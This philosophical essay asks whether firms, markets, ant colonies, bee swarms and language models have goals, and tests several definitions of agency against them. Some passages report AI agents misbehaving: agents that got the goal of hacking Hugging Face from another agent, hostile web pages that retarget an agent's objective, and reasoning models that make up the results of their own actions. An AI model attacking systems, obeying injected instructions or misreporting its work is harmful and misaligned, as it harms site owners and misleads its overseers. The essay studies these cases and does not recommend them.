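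An individualist can reply that the directors' views on P and Q, together with the voting procedure, still fix the result. List and Pettit accept this, since they claim only that the function is complicated. But the individualist can add that directors know how the procedure works. Director 2 may see that honest votes on P and Q will lead to a shop that she expects to fail. If she votes no on P despite believing it, P loses two to one and the board drops the plan. An observer who treats the board as an agent weighing evidence would conclude that it doubts the town has enough customers. An observer of the directors would know that two of them are sure the town has enough, and could predict that director 2 would vote honestly again if the board voted directly on the shop.

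*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence of group agency in a court's rulings, where a majority may support the rationale of a decision while only a minority supports one of its stated premises. If the rationale and the premise carried equal weight as precedents, this would suggest that the court has a mind of its own. If majority-supported rationales carried more weight, the judges' own views would be enough to explain the pattern. The study found no discontinuity between the attitudes of the group and those of its members. This weakens the inference from List and Pettit's theorem to a group mind, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself, which is a mathematical result.

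### Markets without a single utility function

Markets raise the problem in another form, because they can look rational without holding any votes. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices in financial markets already reflect the available information, so outsiders can't reliably profit from the market's mistakes. *Coherence theorems* state, roughly, that if nobody can drain a trader of money through a series of trades, the trader acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Wentworth recalls combining these ideas and asking what a financial market's utility function was.

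In general, a market doesn't behave like a single consumer with fixed tastes. Suppose a market has 10 apples and 10 loaves of bread for sale. Ann spends three quarters of her money on apples and the rest on bread, and Ben does the reverse. If Ann has £80 and Ben has £20, they spend £65 on apples and £35 on bread, so an apple costs £6.50 and a loaf £3.50. If £60 then moves from Ann to Ben, the two prices swap. An apple used to be worth nearly two loaves and is now worth about half a loaf, although the goods and both people's tastes are the same. A single consumer with fixed tastes would have put the same relative value on the goods both times.

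Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes the distribution of wealth as a hidden variable inside the market. An observer could include this distribution in the market's goal. With suitable utility functions for Ann and Ben, the market maximizes 0.8 times Ann's utility plus 0.2 times Ben's before the change in fashion, and 0.2 times Ann's plus 0.8 times Ben's afterwards. But this goal changes whenever money moves between people with different tastes.

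In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman made a related criticism of economists' habit of modelling a whole economy as one typical consumer. He showed that even when this consumer's choices match the economy's totals, the consumer may prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the reverse. A goal that fits the market's behaviour may therefore be one that everyone in the market opposes.

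Wentworth suggested modelling a market as a committee in which each member has a veto, since a trade needs the consent of everyone involved. Suppose Ann and Ben's present arrangement gives each a utility of 1. They would both agree to move to X, which is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben, or to Y, which is worth 3 to Ann and 6 to Ben. Ann would then veto a move from X to Y, and Ben would veto a move from Y to X, so the result depends on which offer came first.

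Ann and Ben's joint preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked, including X and Y. If the two were indifferent between X and Y, they would switch from Y to an improved version of X that is worth 7 to Ann and 4 to Ben, but Ben would veto that switch too. Nobody can exploit them, because each change they accept leaves both at least as well off, yet they maximize no single utility function.

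Wentworth later revised this view after an exchange that *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a market have a reason to fill the gaps by contract. Suppose Ann and Ben expect one of two offers, with equal probability. One would raise Ann's utility by 5 and lower Ben's by 1, and the other would raise Ben's by 5 and lower Ann's by 1. Each would veto the offer that lowers their own utility, so they would accept neither. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, and together they act as if maximizing the sum of their utilities. Insurance against the change in fashion would likewise have kept the price of apples the same whichever way fashion went.

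This works only if people can foresee the offers and will keep their word after losing. Traders in a modern financial market can write many such contracts, but nobody can insure themselves before birth against being born poor. The argument gives a reason to expect some markets to come closer to having a single goal, but it doesn't show that any real market has one.

### Whether a market pursues equilibrium

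Even a market with no utility function might have a simpler goal, such as balancing supply and demand. Suppose buyers want 100 − 10p tonnes of grain at a price of p pounds a tonne and growers offer 15p tonnes, so supply equals demand at £4. Traders raise the price by 2 pence for each tonne of unmet demand and lower it by 2 pence for each tonne of surplus. Starting from £2, the price rises to £3, £3.50 and £3.75, getting closer to £4 each time. If someone moves the price away from £4, it returns towards £4.

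Flint's definition includes this market for the same reason that it includes a ball in a valley. But if traders react five times as strongly, a price of £3 goes to £5.50, then £1.75, moving further from £4 each time. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods in which a standard rule for adjusting prices makes them circle the equilibrium forever.

Traders can produce equilibrium without aiming at it, or at much else. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) ran simulated markets in which programs made random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. These markets still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. Most of this efficiency came from the market's rules, though an observer might have attributed it to clever traders or to the market itself aiming at equilibrium.

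The growers can raise the price above £4 a tonne by agreeing to sell less, which shows that £4 was never the market's goal. At £4 they sell 60 tonnes for £240. If they agree to bring only 50 tonnes, buyers will pay £5 a tonne, and the growers receive £250 for less grain. The price stays at £5 as long as the agreement holds. Saying that £5 is the equilibrium for growers who act together, and that the market was pursuing equilibrium all along, predicts nothing that the traders' own aims and agreements don't. "Equilibrium" then just means whatever results from those aims and agreements.

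### House-hunting ants

Insect colonies allow a more direct comparison of a group with its members. In a 2009 *Science News* feature by Susan Milius, the biologist Nigel Franks said the lovely thing about colonies is that researchers can take them apart and put them back together. An experimenter can give a colony a choice, then give the same choice to one of its ants alone.

*Temnothorax* ants live in places such as hollow acorns and have to move when their nest breaks. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a scout that finds a suitable site leads a nestmate there in a slow *tandem run*. The recruit inspects the site and may start recruiting too, and ants recruit faster to better sites. Once the number of ants inside reaches a threshold called the *quorum*, scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony.

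The colony can pick the better site even though almost none of its ants have compared the two. Suppose that one scout finds each site, that the number of ants doubles every 10 minutes at the good site and every 20 minutes at the poor one, and that the quorum is 10 ants. The good site reaches the quorum after about 33 minutes, when the poor site has about 3 ants. The University of Bristol reports that, in experiments with tagged ants, colonies chose the better nest even when it was nine times further away. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* explains such choices by assuming that each ant accepts or rejects a site by a fixed standard.

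This doesn't make talk about the colony redundant, because colonies and single ants can have different preferences. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 ant colonies a dark nest with a large entrance (A) or a bright nest with a small one (B). Ants prefer darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage, and the colonies split about equally. The experimenters then added *decoys*, such as a nest like B but even brighter, which had no effect on the colonies. Such a decoy often makes people and animals favour the option it resembles, though that option is no better than before.

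Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave a choice of this kind to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which unattractive decoy they had met, while the colonies kept the same preference. An observer who assumed that a colony prefers what its average member would choose alone would therefore mispredict the colony's choices. The observer could still predict them from the members, but only by modelling how the ants interact.

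Other tests show that colonies aren't always better agents than single ants. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested 90 colonies and 92 single ants with a good nest, a poor nest or both. When both were available, single ants chose the poor one about 16 per cent of the time and colonies about 18 per cent. If we treat this as a choice between two options, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives nearly the same result for each, 0.25 nats for single ants and 0.22 for colonies. Timing differed more. Single ants took longer with two nests than with one, as if they were comparing them, whereas colonies took less time with two, as if they settled on whichever site reached the quorum first.

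The ranking changes with the task:

- With eight nests, four good and four poor, lone ants chose a good one only 50 per cent of the time, as Science News reported, so they score 0 on the same measure. Colonies did as well as they had with two nests.
- When the difference between two nests is hard to perceive, colonies do better, but when it is easy, single ants do, according to Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*. On the easiest version, National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* puts single ants at about 90 per cent correct and colonies at about 80, or 0.37 and 0.19 nats.

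Isolated ants are also an unnatural comparison, since a worker rarely chooses a home by herself.

In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) doubt that "rational" is the right word for what colonies do. In their model, each option attracts more members the more it already has. When this feedback is strong, adding an option can change the group's choice between the others. Slime moulds have strong feedback and change their preferences when experimenters add options. The ants' tandem runs provide only weak feedback, which may be why decoys don't affect colonies. On this account, the colony's consistency is a by-product of how ants recruit and needn't reflect a single goal that the colony applies to every option.

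Colonies' preferences can also change. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes another experiment, in which 26 colonies had to choose repeatedly between nests that differed only in entrance size. The number that preferred a small entrance to a dark interior rose from 10 to 17. Among 28 colonies that chose between nests differing only in light level, the number that preferred the darker nest rose only from 16 to 19. The colonies had changed how much weight they gave each feature, though they may have kept the broader goal of finding a safe nest.

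### House-hunting honeybees

Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, studied the same kind of decision in honeybees. When a colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a cavity. Returning scouts advertise the cavities they have found with *waggle dances*, which show other bees the direction and distance to each site.

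Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested swarms on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few natural nest sites. They put out five boxes, one with 40 litres of space and four with only 15. The swarms chose the large box in four of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1 per cent of the time.

Dances for better sites last longer, and Seeley found that a scout shortens her dance by about 15 circuits each time she returns from the site. If a scout from the large box starts with 90 circuits and a scout from a small one starts with 30, the first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in all, and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45. The first scout's initial dance is three times as long as the second's, but she performs seven times as many circuits in total, without either scout seeing the other's box.

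Scouts also interfere with each other. In an experiment with two identical boxes, Seeley and his colleagues marked visitors to each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received *stop signals*, short beeps delivered with a butt of the head, mostly from scouts who had visited the other box. In the researchers' model, these signals can prevent a deadlock between equally good sites. Neurons that favour competing options inhibit each other in many models of the brain, so the swarm resembles a single decision-maker in its mechanism as well as in its result. No bee acts as a chief executive, and the queen takes no part in the choice.

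### Verdicts on the collectives

The table applies the main definitions to the bakery, the market and the insects, and adds what each definition requires.

| Definition | Firm | Market | Ant colony or bee swarm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | a score, if profit is the measure | no score without a choice of whose preferences count | 2.3 bits for picking the best of five boxes | one ranking of outcomes |
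| Flint's convergence | passes if it returns to a profitable price after mistakes | passes if prices settle | passes, since it ends up in a good nest from many starts | a target, but no central part |
| Hubinger and colleagues' internal search | passes if a manager compares prices by expected profit | fails, though many traders pass | fails on a strict reading | an explicitly represented objective |
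| Kenton and colleagues' adaptation | an agent | many agents with different goals | one agent, if the workers' goals are identical | decisions that respond to their effects |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | high if prices track profit | depends on which utility function the tester tries | 0.22 nats for ant colonies choosing between two nests | a utility function and a list of decisions |
| List and Pettit's conditions | an agent if its decisions stay consistent | fails, since nothing specifies how the market should be | depends on whether recruitment counts as representing | attitudes that belong to the whole |

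None of these definitions mentions a body, but some are much easier to satisfy with a central decision-maker. Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on where the objective is. A manager's spreadsheet can hold an objective for the whole firm, whereas a swarm's standard for a good nest exists only as a tendency in each scout, and the swarm compares sites through dancing and recruitment. A looser reading of the definition would include the swarm, but it would also include natural selection and the sieve.

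Kenton and colleagues' procedure doesn't require an agent to have a central controller. It merges a person and a robot that share exactly the same goal into one agent. That looked like a fault, but many biologists would want the same result for a colony of cooperating workers. The procedure would treat the workers as separate agents if their interests diverged, as they do when honeybee workers lay their own eggs. Biologists who study the same ants disagree about how to interpret the colony's behaviour. PBS's *How ants respond to predators suggests superorganism capabilities* reports that Thomas O'Shea-Wheller sees a single living thing in a colony's coordinated responses to different kinds of attack, while Takao Sasaki questions whether that coordination is unique.

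*A Matter of Time* makes the strongest assumption about a body, because it traces all goals to a system's own effort to stay in existence. A swarm looking for a home before the weather worsens arguably meets this condition, but a bakery whose owners would close it to sell the building does not, even if it sets its prices carefully.

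## Language models as test cases

An ant colony can choose a nest that few of its ants have compared with another. A similar gap between part and whole appears in language models, because people use the phrase for at least four different things:

- *A network trained only to predict text*, also known as a base model. It takes some text and gives every *token* (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next.
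- *A character in the text.* If a program draws a token from the network's forecast, adds it to the text and runs the network again, the text grows. It may come to include a detective with a case to solve, or a helpful assistant.
- *The same network after reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earned a reward more likely. Levine lists several kinds of further training that companies now use, including training to follow instructions, to have a certain personality, and to get mathematics and code right.
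- *A deployed system.* A program runs the network over and over, gives it tools such as a web browser, and stores notes between runs. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours.

The first two cases can involve the same network. The third changes the network's internal numbers, and the fourth adds a program around it.

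### What the earlier definitions expected

In 2020, a commenter on Flint's essay imagined a giant network trained to predict real-world data, paired with a second program that takes a task and works out how to consult the network. The commenter concluded that the two together would be an optimizing AI, though neither would be one alone.

Current coding systems are much like this. Suppose a network writes a correct fix for a certain bug 30 per cent of the time, and a program tests each fix and requests another until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If someone breaks the file again halfway through, the tests fail and the program requests more fixes. Under Flint's definition, the network, the tests and the program that repeats the attempts together form an optimizing system, and the network is one component of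 it.

| Case | Flint's convergence | Hubinger and colleagues' internal search | MacDermott and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only network | fails, since a different prompt leads to a different end | open, since a forecast is only an estimate | high for forecasting, low for most other goals |
| Chess champion in a transcript | passes until the text changes subject | depends on how the network finds the moves | high for winning |
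| Network after reinforcement learning | passes on tasks like those in training | passes if written reasoning counts as internal | high for outcomes it reliably produces |
| Deployed system | passes if it retries after failures | as above | high if it usually finishes its tasks |

The prediction-only network fails Flint's test because it has no single target, whereas a Go program plays to win from any position. A text the network continues will probably end as a recipe if it opens as one, and with a verdict if it opens as a murder trial.

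A language model's result on the third measure depends on what the tester treats as its output. Suppose people continue "I'd like a cup of" with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and with "coffee" otherwise, and the network forecasts those same probabilities. Training penalizes surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. The 70/30 forecast has an average surprise of 0.61 nats, which is the lowest possible; a 90/10 forecast has 0.76. But if the output is a word that a program draws from the forecast, and the goal is to match what a person wrote, the network succeeds only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Always choosing "tea" would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

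Networks trained to reason raise a new difficulty for the internal-search definition. They often write out several approaches to a problem and compare them before answering. This search is readable, but the tester has to decide whether text that a network writes and then reads back counts as internal. Even a clear case of search wouldn't show that reward is the network's goal. Levine notes that systems trained to maximize a reward often don't adopt it as their goal, especially in conditions unlike those in training.

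### Simulators and role play

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed an influential way to distinguish the first two cases. On this account, a network trained on prediction is a simulator, and the characters in its text are *simulacra*, the things it simulates. The network produces the characters' behavior roughly as the laws of physics determine where a thrown ball lands, without having a goal for the outcome, so it doesn't share the detective's goal of solving the case.

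In chess, for example, a network that predicts text well will continue the record of a game between champions with strong moves. It will continue a game between beginners with blunders, although it could produce better moves. It also writes the moves for both sides. An observer who assumed that the network wanted to win would therefore predict its moves badly, though the same assumption would work well for a champion. According to janus, a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and its own ability limits only how competent those agents can be.

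In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a related account of chat assistants. They suggest that an assistant plays a part, and that it is often better to think of it as keeping many possible parts open at once. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person chooses an object at the start, but an assistant may answer without having chosen one. Suppose four objects still fit the assistant's answers when the user asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that reply repeatedly, the assistant may name all four at different times.

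This is a good test for a lasting commitment, but the result depends on the system around the network. If the assistant can write "teapot" in a private note before the first question and read the note throughout the game, it can name the teapot every time. The note needs only a few words of storage, and current systems often have far more.

Reinforcement learning weakens the simulator account in another way. Suppose people solve a certain puzzle 20 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of their answers would also be right 20 per cent of the time. Training that rewards correct answers might raise this to 90 per cent, and the network would then no longer match the text that people write. Even if the network now simulates a better puzzle-solver, there is much less reason to assign the goals to that character rather than to the network, because the character didn't come from the prompt or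 from any writer in the training text, and it appears across a great many prompts.

The comparison with acting also breaks down once a system has tools. An actor who plays a burglar steals nothing, but a system that plays a burglar and controls a bank account may really take the money. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and warn that role play by a system that can act in the world may do as much harm as the real thing. Their account is a reason not to infer a lasting self from an assistant's remarks about wanting to survive, but it is no reason to worry less about what a system with tools might do.

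### Adapting without retraining

Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test generally does not count a network trained by reinforcement learning as an agent once training has ended, because its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is then frozen. They do count the training process as an agent, much as they count a thermostat together with its designers as one. A frozen Go network fits this verdict, because it keeps playing for the larger territory even if the players agree that the smaller one wins.

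Language models fit it less well. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because a tester can tell them that their actions now have different effects. A tester can tell a language model the same thing. Suppose a model steers a robot towards a charger on its right by writing "left" or "right", and writes "right" in 95 of 100 runs. The tester then adds a sentence to the prompt saying that someone has crossed the robot's wires, so each command moves it the opposite way. The model now writes "left" in 90 of 100 runs, although its weights have not changed.

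The policy has adapted if "policy" means the rule for driving this robot. If it means the complete rule that maps every possible prompt to an output, the policy is the same as before, because that rule always included a response to prompts about crossed wires.

The first reading would exclude people along with the frozen network, because someone could describe a newborn's brain, including all its ways of learning, as one fixed rule that maps everything the person will ever perceive to everything they will do. People are the definition's clearest positive case, so the tester needs the second reading, on which a frozen network can pass.

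That reading also includes some very simple systems. A table with one row for normal wires and another for crossed wires would pass this test, much as a thermostat does if it records whether its output warms the room. As with thermostats, rating systems by degree is more informative than a yes or no. The language model would rank well above the table because it can handle changes that no engineer prepared it for.

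*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* grades systems in this way. It rates a language model's adaptation as *contextual*, meaning that the model's input changes how it processes information while its weights stay the same. A robotic gripper that updates its own settings after a failed grasp gets a higher grade, and people, who can abandon a whole strategy, get the highest. The language model gets the lowest grade for its knowledge of what actions do, because it supposedly has only correlations between prompts and responses. Success with the crossed wires would be some evidence against that grade, since the model has to work out what each command would now do, but its training data might also have included many stories about crossed wires.

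A tester can check for this kind of shortcut by mentioning the crossed wires but adding that a person with a remote control is now steering, so the commands do nothing. A model that still switches to "left" is responding to the words rather than to the effects of its actions. The tester can also leave out the explanation and let the model see that its first five commands moved the robot the wrong way. If the model doesn't switch, the tester still has to find out whether it understood the change.

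### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. The drone sets a pizza down in traffic because of a false belief rather than a bad goal. We can't always tell the two apart from behaviour alone, since the same actions fit many combinations of goal and belief. Two studies of language models try to distinguish them, one by measuring ability separately and the other by looking inside the network.

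In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues asked models to build towers from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. A random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17. If the model measures well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, and could average only 16.2, would score 1 if it reached that average.

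The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. With one reading of each block, a 9-centimetre block looks shorter than an 8-centimetre one about 20 per cent of the time. With the average of 16 readings, this happens less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, to see how well it could measure. When they then set the larger task, every model took fewer readings per block. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and continued without taking them.

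Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the program replaced 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on this version but still scored very high, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its score was lower.

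The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and mostly also on a measure of how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Encouragement to "really go for it" improved one model's results, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score still has more than one explanation. A model may not see how the small tasks fit together, though judging by the logs, these models nearly always did. It may also be pursuing another goal, such as brevity. Companies often train models to keep their answers short, which could lead a model to stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only devotion to the goal in the prompt. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken all of them. They left out models trained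 to reason at length because these often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, although the method still applies.

The second study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model moved one square at a time through grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, and received the whole grid as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

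The model also picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs where there was no door to open, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. A tester who saw only the moves towards the key might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

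To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to decode a map from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against the decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent would have been right on that map. In grids 11 squares wide, for example, about 159 of every 1,000 moves were wrong, and about 118 of those would have been right on the decoded map. Only the other 41 or so would need a different explanation, such as weaker goal-directedness.

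This is a promising way to tell the faulty drone from the malicious one, but the results probably overstate how well it works. There are only four possible moves, so a wrong map will match some mistakes by chance. The decoded map was also worse than the real grid at predicting the model's moves overall, at 77.3 per cent against 84.1 for grids of this width. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the predictions, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

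The researchers also couldn't show that the map guides the moves. The model's choices didn't change when they altered its activity in a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once. A network may not use a map that a probe can read, at least not in the form the probe reads.

### Current definitions and the argument from incidents

Some recent definitions apply only to the fourth case, and so avoid the question of what goal the network has. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent by four parts: a goal, a persistent memory, a set of possible actions and observations, and a *policy generator*, which works out what to do while the system is running. A system that remembers earlier conversations and chooses its own steps towards a user's objective is an agent under this definition. Neither a language model without memory nor a program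 that restarts crashed servers by a fixed rule is an agent, although the program would pass Flint's test.

Foster concedes that the network inside an agent is a fixed function. He cares that nobody had to list the useful courses of action or supply a complete model of the task beforehand. This seems a sensible distinction for engineers, who can't inspect a plan that doesn't exist yet. It is less convincing as an account of where goals come from, because a text file of notes can supply the missing memory.

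Foster also points out that these systems process a web page the same way as an instruction from their user, so a hostile page can give them a new objective. In Flint's terms, one sentence is enough to retarget them. This matters for any attempt to assign them a goal, because an observer who knows only what the user asked for may then predict the system badly, even if it pursues its new objective with great persistence.

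Some writers reject all talk of goals and beliefs in language models. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that a language model "does not feel, or believe, or understand, or prefer", and that people think otherwise because they instinctively attribute a mind to anything that converses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no strong evidence for the kinds of agency people ascribe to these systems. It considers an argument that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model's internal states correspond to those things. It responds that even if this argument is right, words can refer to something without the model intending anything by them.

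These are good reasons to distrust a model's statements about itself, since a network trained on human writing will produce sentences about wanting things whatever is going on inside it. They are weaker reasons to distrust the block and grid experiments, where the researchers scored actions.

Levine takes the opposite side. He calls it an "old reflex" to say that software can't have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. He thinks this is right about calculators, but that Dennett's intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site, and they got it from another AI agent, not from a person. The researchers who investigated the attack relied on transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to carry it out.

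On Levine's account, no person chose the goal of hacking the site, and an observer who considered only the goals that people had given the agents would have missed it. The incident therefore counts against the claim that the goal always belongs to the operator. People did build the agents, but that doesn't make the goal indirectly theirs in the way a thermostat's is, because people choose the temperature a thermostat keeps. The incident doesn't settle whether the goal belonged to the network, to the characters it was producing or to the group of agents, but an investigator trying to predict the group's next move would not have needed to know.

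## Checking whether a verdict survives a change of description

An investigator of the Hugging Face attack could treat one network, a character in its text or the whole group of agents as the thing with a goal. Most test cases allow choices like this, which is why a careful tester also runs the definition on a second description. There are four main ways to redescribe a case:

- Move the boundary, for instance by counting a thermostat's designers as part of the system.
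- Merge or split states, for instance by recording a mouse's direction only as "towards the cheese" or "not towards it".
- Change the time window, for instance by watching a population of moths for fifty years instead of one summer.
- Change the candidate goals. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that an observer can add such conditions without end.

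Merging states can change a score a great deal. Suppose a ball sinks in a conical water tank with its point at the bottom. An observer uses horizontal planes to divide the tank into 8 cells of equal volume and gives them equal weight. The ball ends up in the lowest cell, so it scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits, on Yudkowsky's measure. A second observer redraws the grid by depth. The volume of a cone grows with the cube of its height, so the lowest eighth of the volume takes up half the depth. That cell now has half the weight, and the score falls to −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit, though the ball is in the same place.

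The new grid can also reverse a ranking. A ball that sinks to the lowest of 4 equal cells in a cylindrical tank scores 2 bits whether the cells are measured by volume or by depth. It therefore ranks below the ball in the cone for the first observer and above it for the second. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to an observer's choices of states and time horizons, and compares systems only when those choices match. This precaution is sensible but doesn't prevent the reversal here, because each observer treats both tanks the same way. The observers agree only that both balls score above zero.

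### Four choices behind a verdict

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every verdict about agency depends on choices like these. It starts from a definition, based on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. The paper argues that an observer has to make a separate choice to apply each condition, and it calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

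The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that where the boundary of a learning program is drawn also affects what counts as its best behaviour. Suppose a robot has to stop when a lamp is red and go when it is green, and the two colours are equally common. A software filter turns the camera's pictures grey before the robot chooses. If the filter is part of the robot, the best possible result is 100 per cent correct, because the colour reaches the robot's camera. If the filter is part of the surroundings, the best possible result is 50 per cent, so a robot that is right half the time is doing as well as it can, although it would fall far short of the best result under the first description.

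Moving the system's boundary can make a goal disappear. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, counts a process as goal-directed if many starting states lead to few final ones. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. With 100 molecules, an observer needs 100 bits to record which chamber each one starts in, and none at the end, when all of them are on the left. The gas therefore seems to have the goal of gathering there. But the demon has to keep a record of where the molecules came from, so the missing 100 bits are in its memory. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the number of possible states doesn't fall, and the process no longer counts as goal-directed.

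Abel and colleagues accept that someone could see the boundary as a special case, because moving it may pick out a different system, so they don't rest their argument on the boundary alone.

One condition for agency is that a system be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. To show that this condition also depends on a frame, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, whose procedure finds agents in a diagram of variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the readings are correct or incorrect. In a diagram with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal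 if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

The example shows that a change of variables can change where a decision appears, which is a weaker claim than Abel and colleagues' claim that it can remove an agent altogether. All three diagrams contain a decision made for the sake of something, and they differ only in where they place it. Leaving out the variables for mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the mouse's ice, does remove an agent.

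A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 °C can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones like this.

In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A frozen language model, for example, adapts if any change in its actions counts as adaptation, but not if its complete rule for choosing actions has to change.

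Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave it to later work to define a reference frame mathematically and prove that agency depends on one. Without that proof, they rely on examples, which mostly show that two plausible frames can disagree about a system. It doesn't follow that the frames are equally good, or that every verdict changes from one good frame to another. For example, a woman who walks round a closed street to reach the baker's meets their four conditions whether or not her shopping bag counts as part of her. Such examples can't establish that the choice of frame is "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues claim.

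### Goals that fit any behaviour

The choice of goals is the easiest to abuse, since an observer can always write down a goal that scores 1 for what a system did and 0 for anything else. A utility function that values all outcomes equally also fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour would score higher. This is the *trivial goal problem*. Abel and colleagues remark that, by this method, a rock can have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

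Preferring simple goals is not a sufficient remedy by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, a rule that turns goals into actions and includes any mistakes the agent tends to make. For every goal, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

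Suppose a chess player is good but often overlooks attacks by knights. All the explanations in the table predict the same moves.

| Her goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| to win | plays well for the goal, but overlooks knights |
| to lose | replaces the goal with its opposite, then plays well for that, but overlooks knights |
| 1 point for each move she would actually make, 0 for others | picks the move with the most points |
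| −1 point for each move she would actually make, 0 for others | picks the move with the fewest points |
| none | makes the moves she would actually make, whatever the goal |

Watching more games wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every position.

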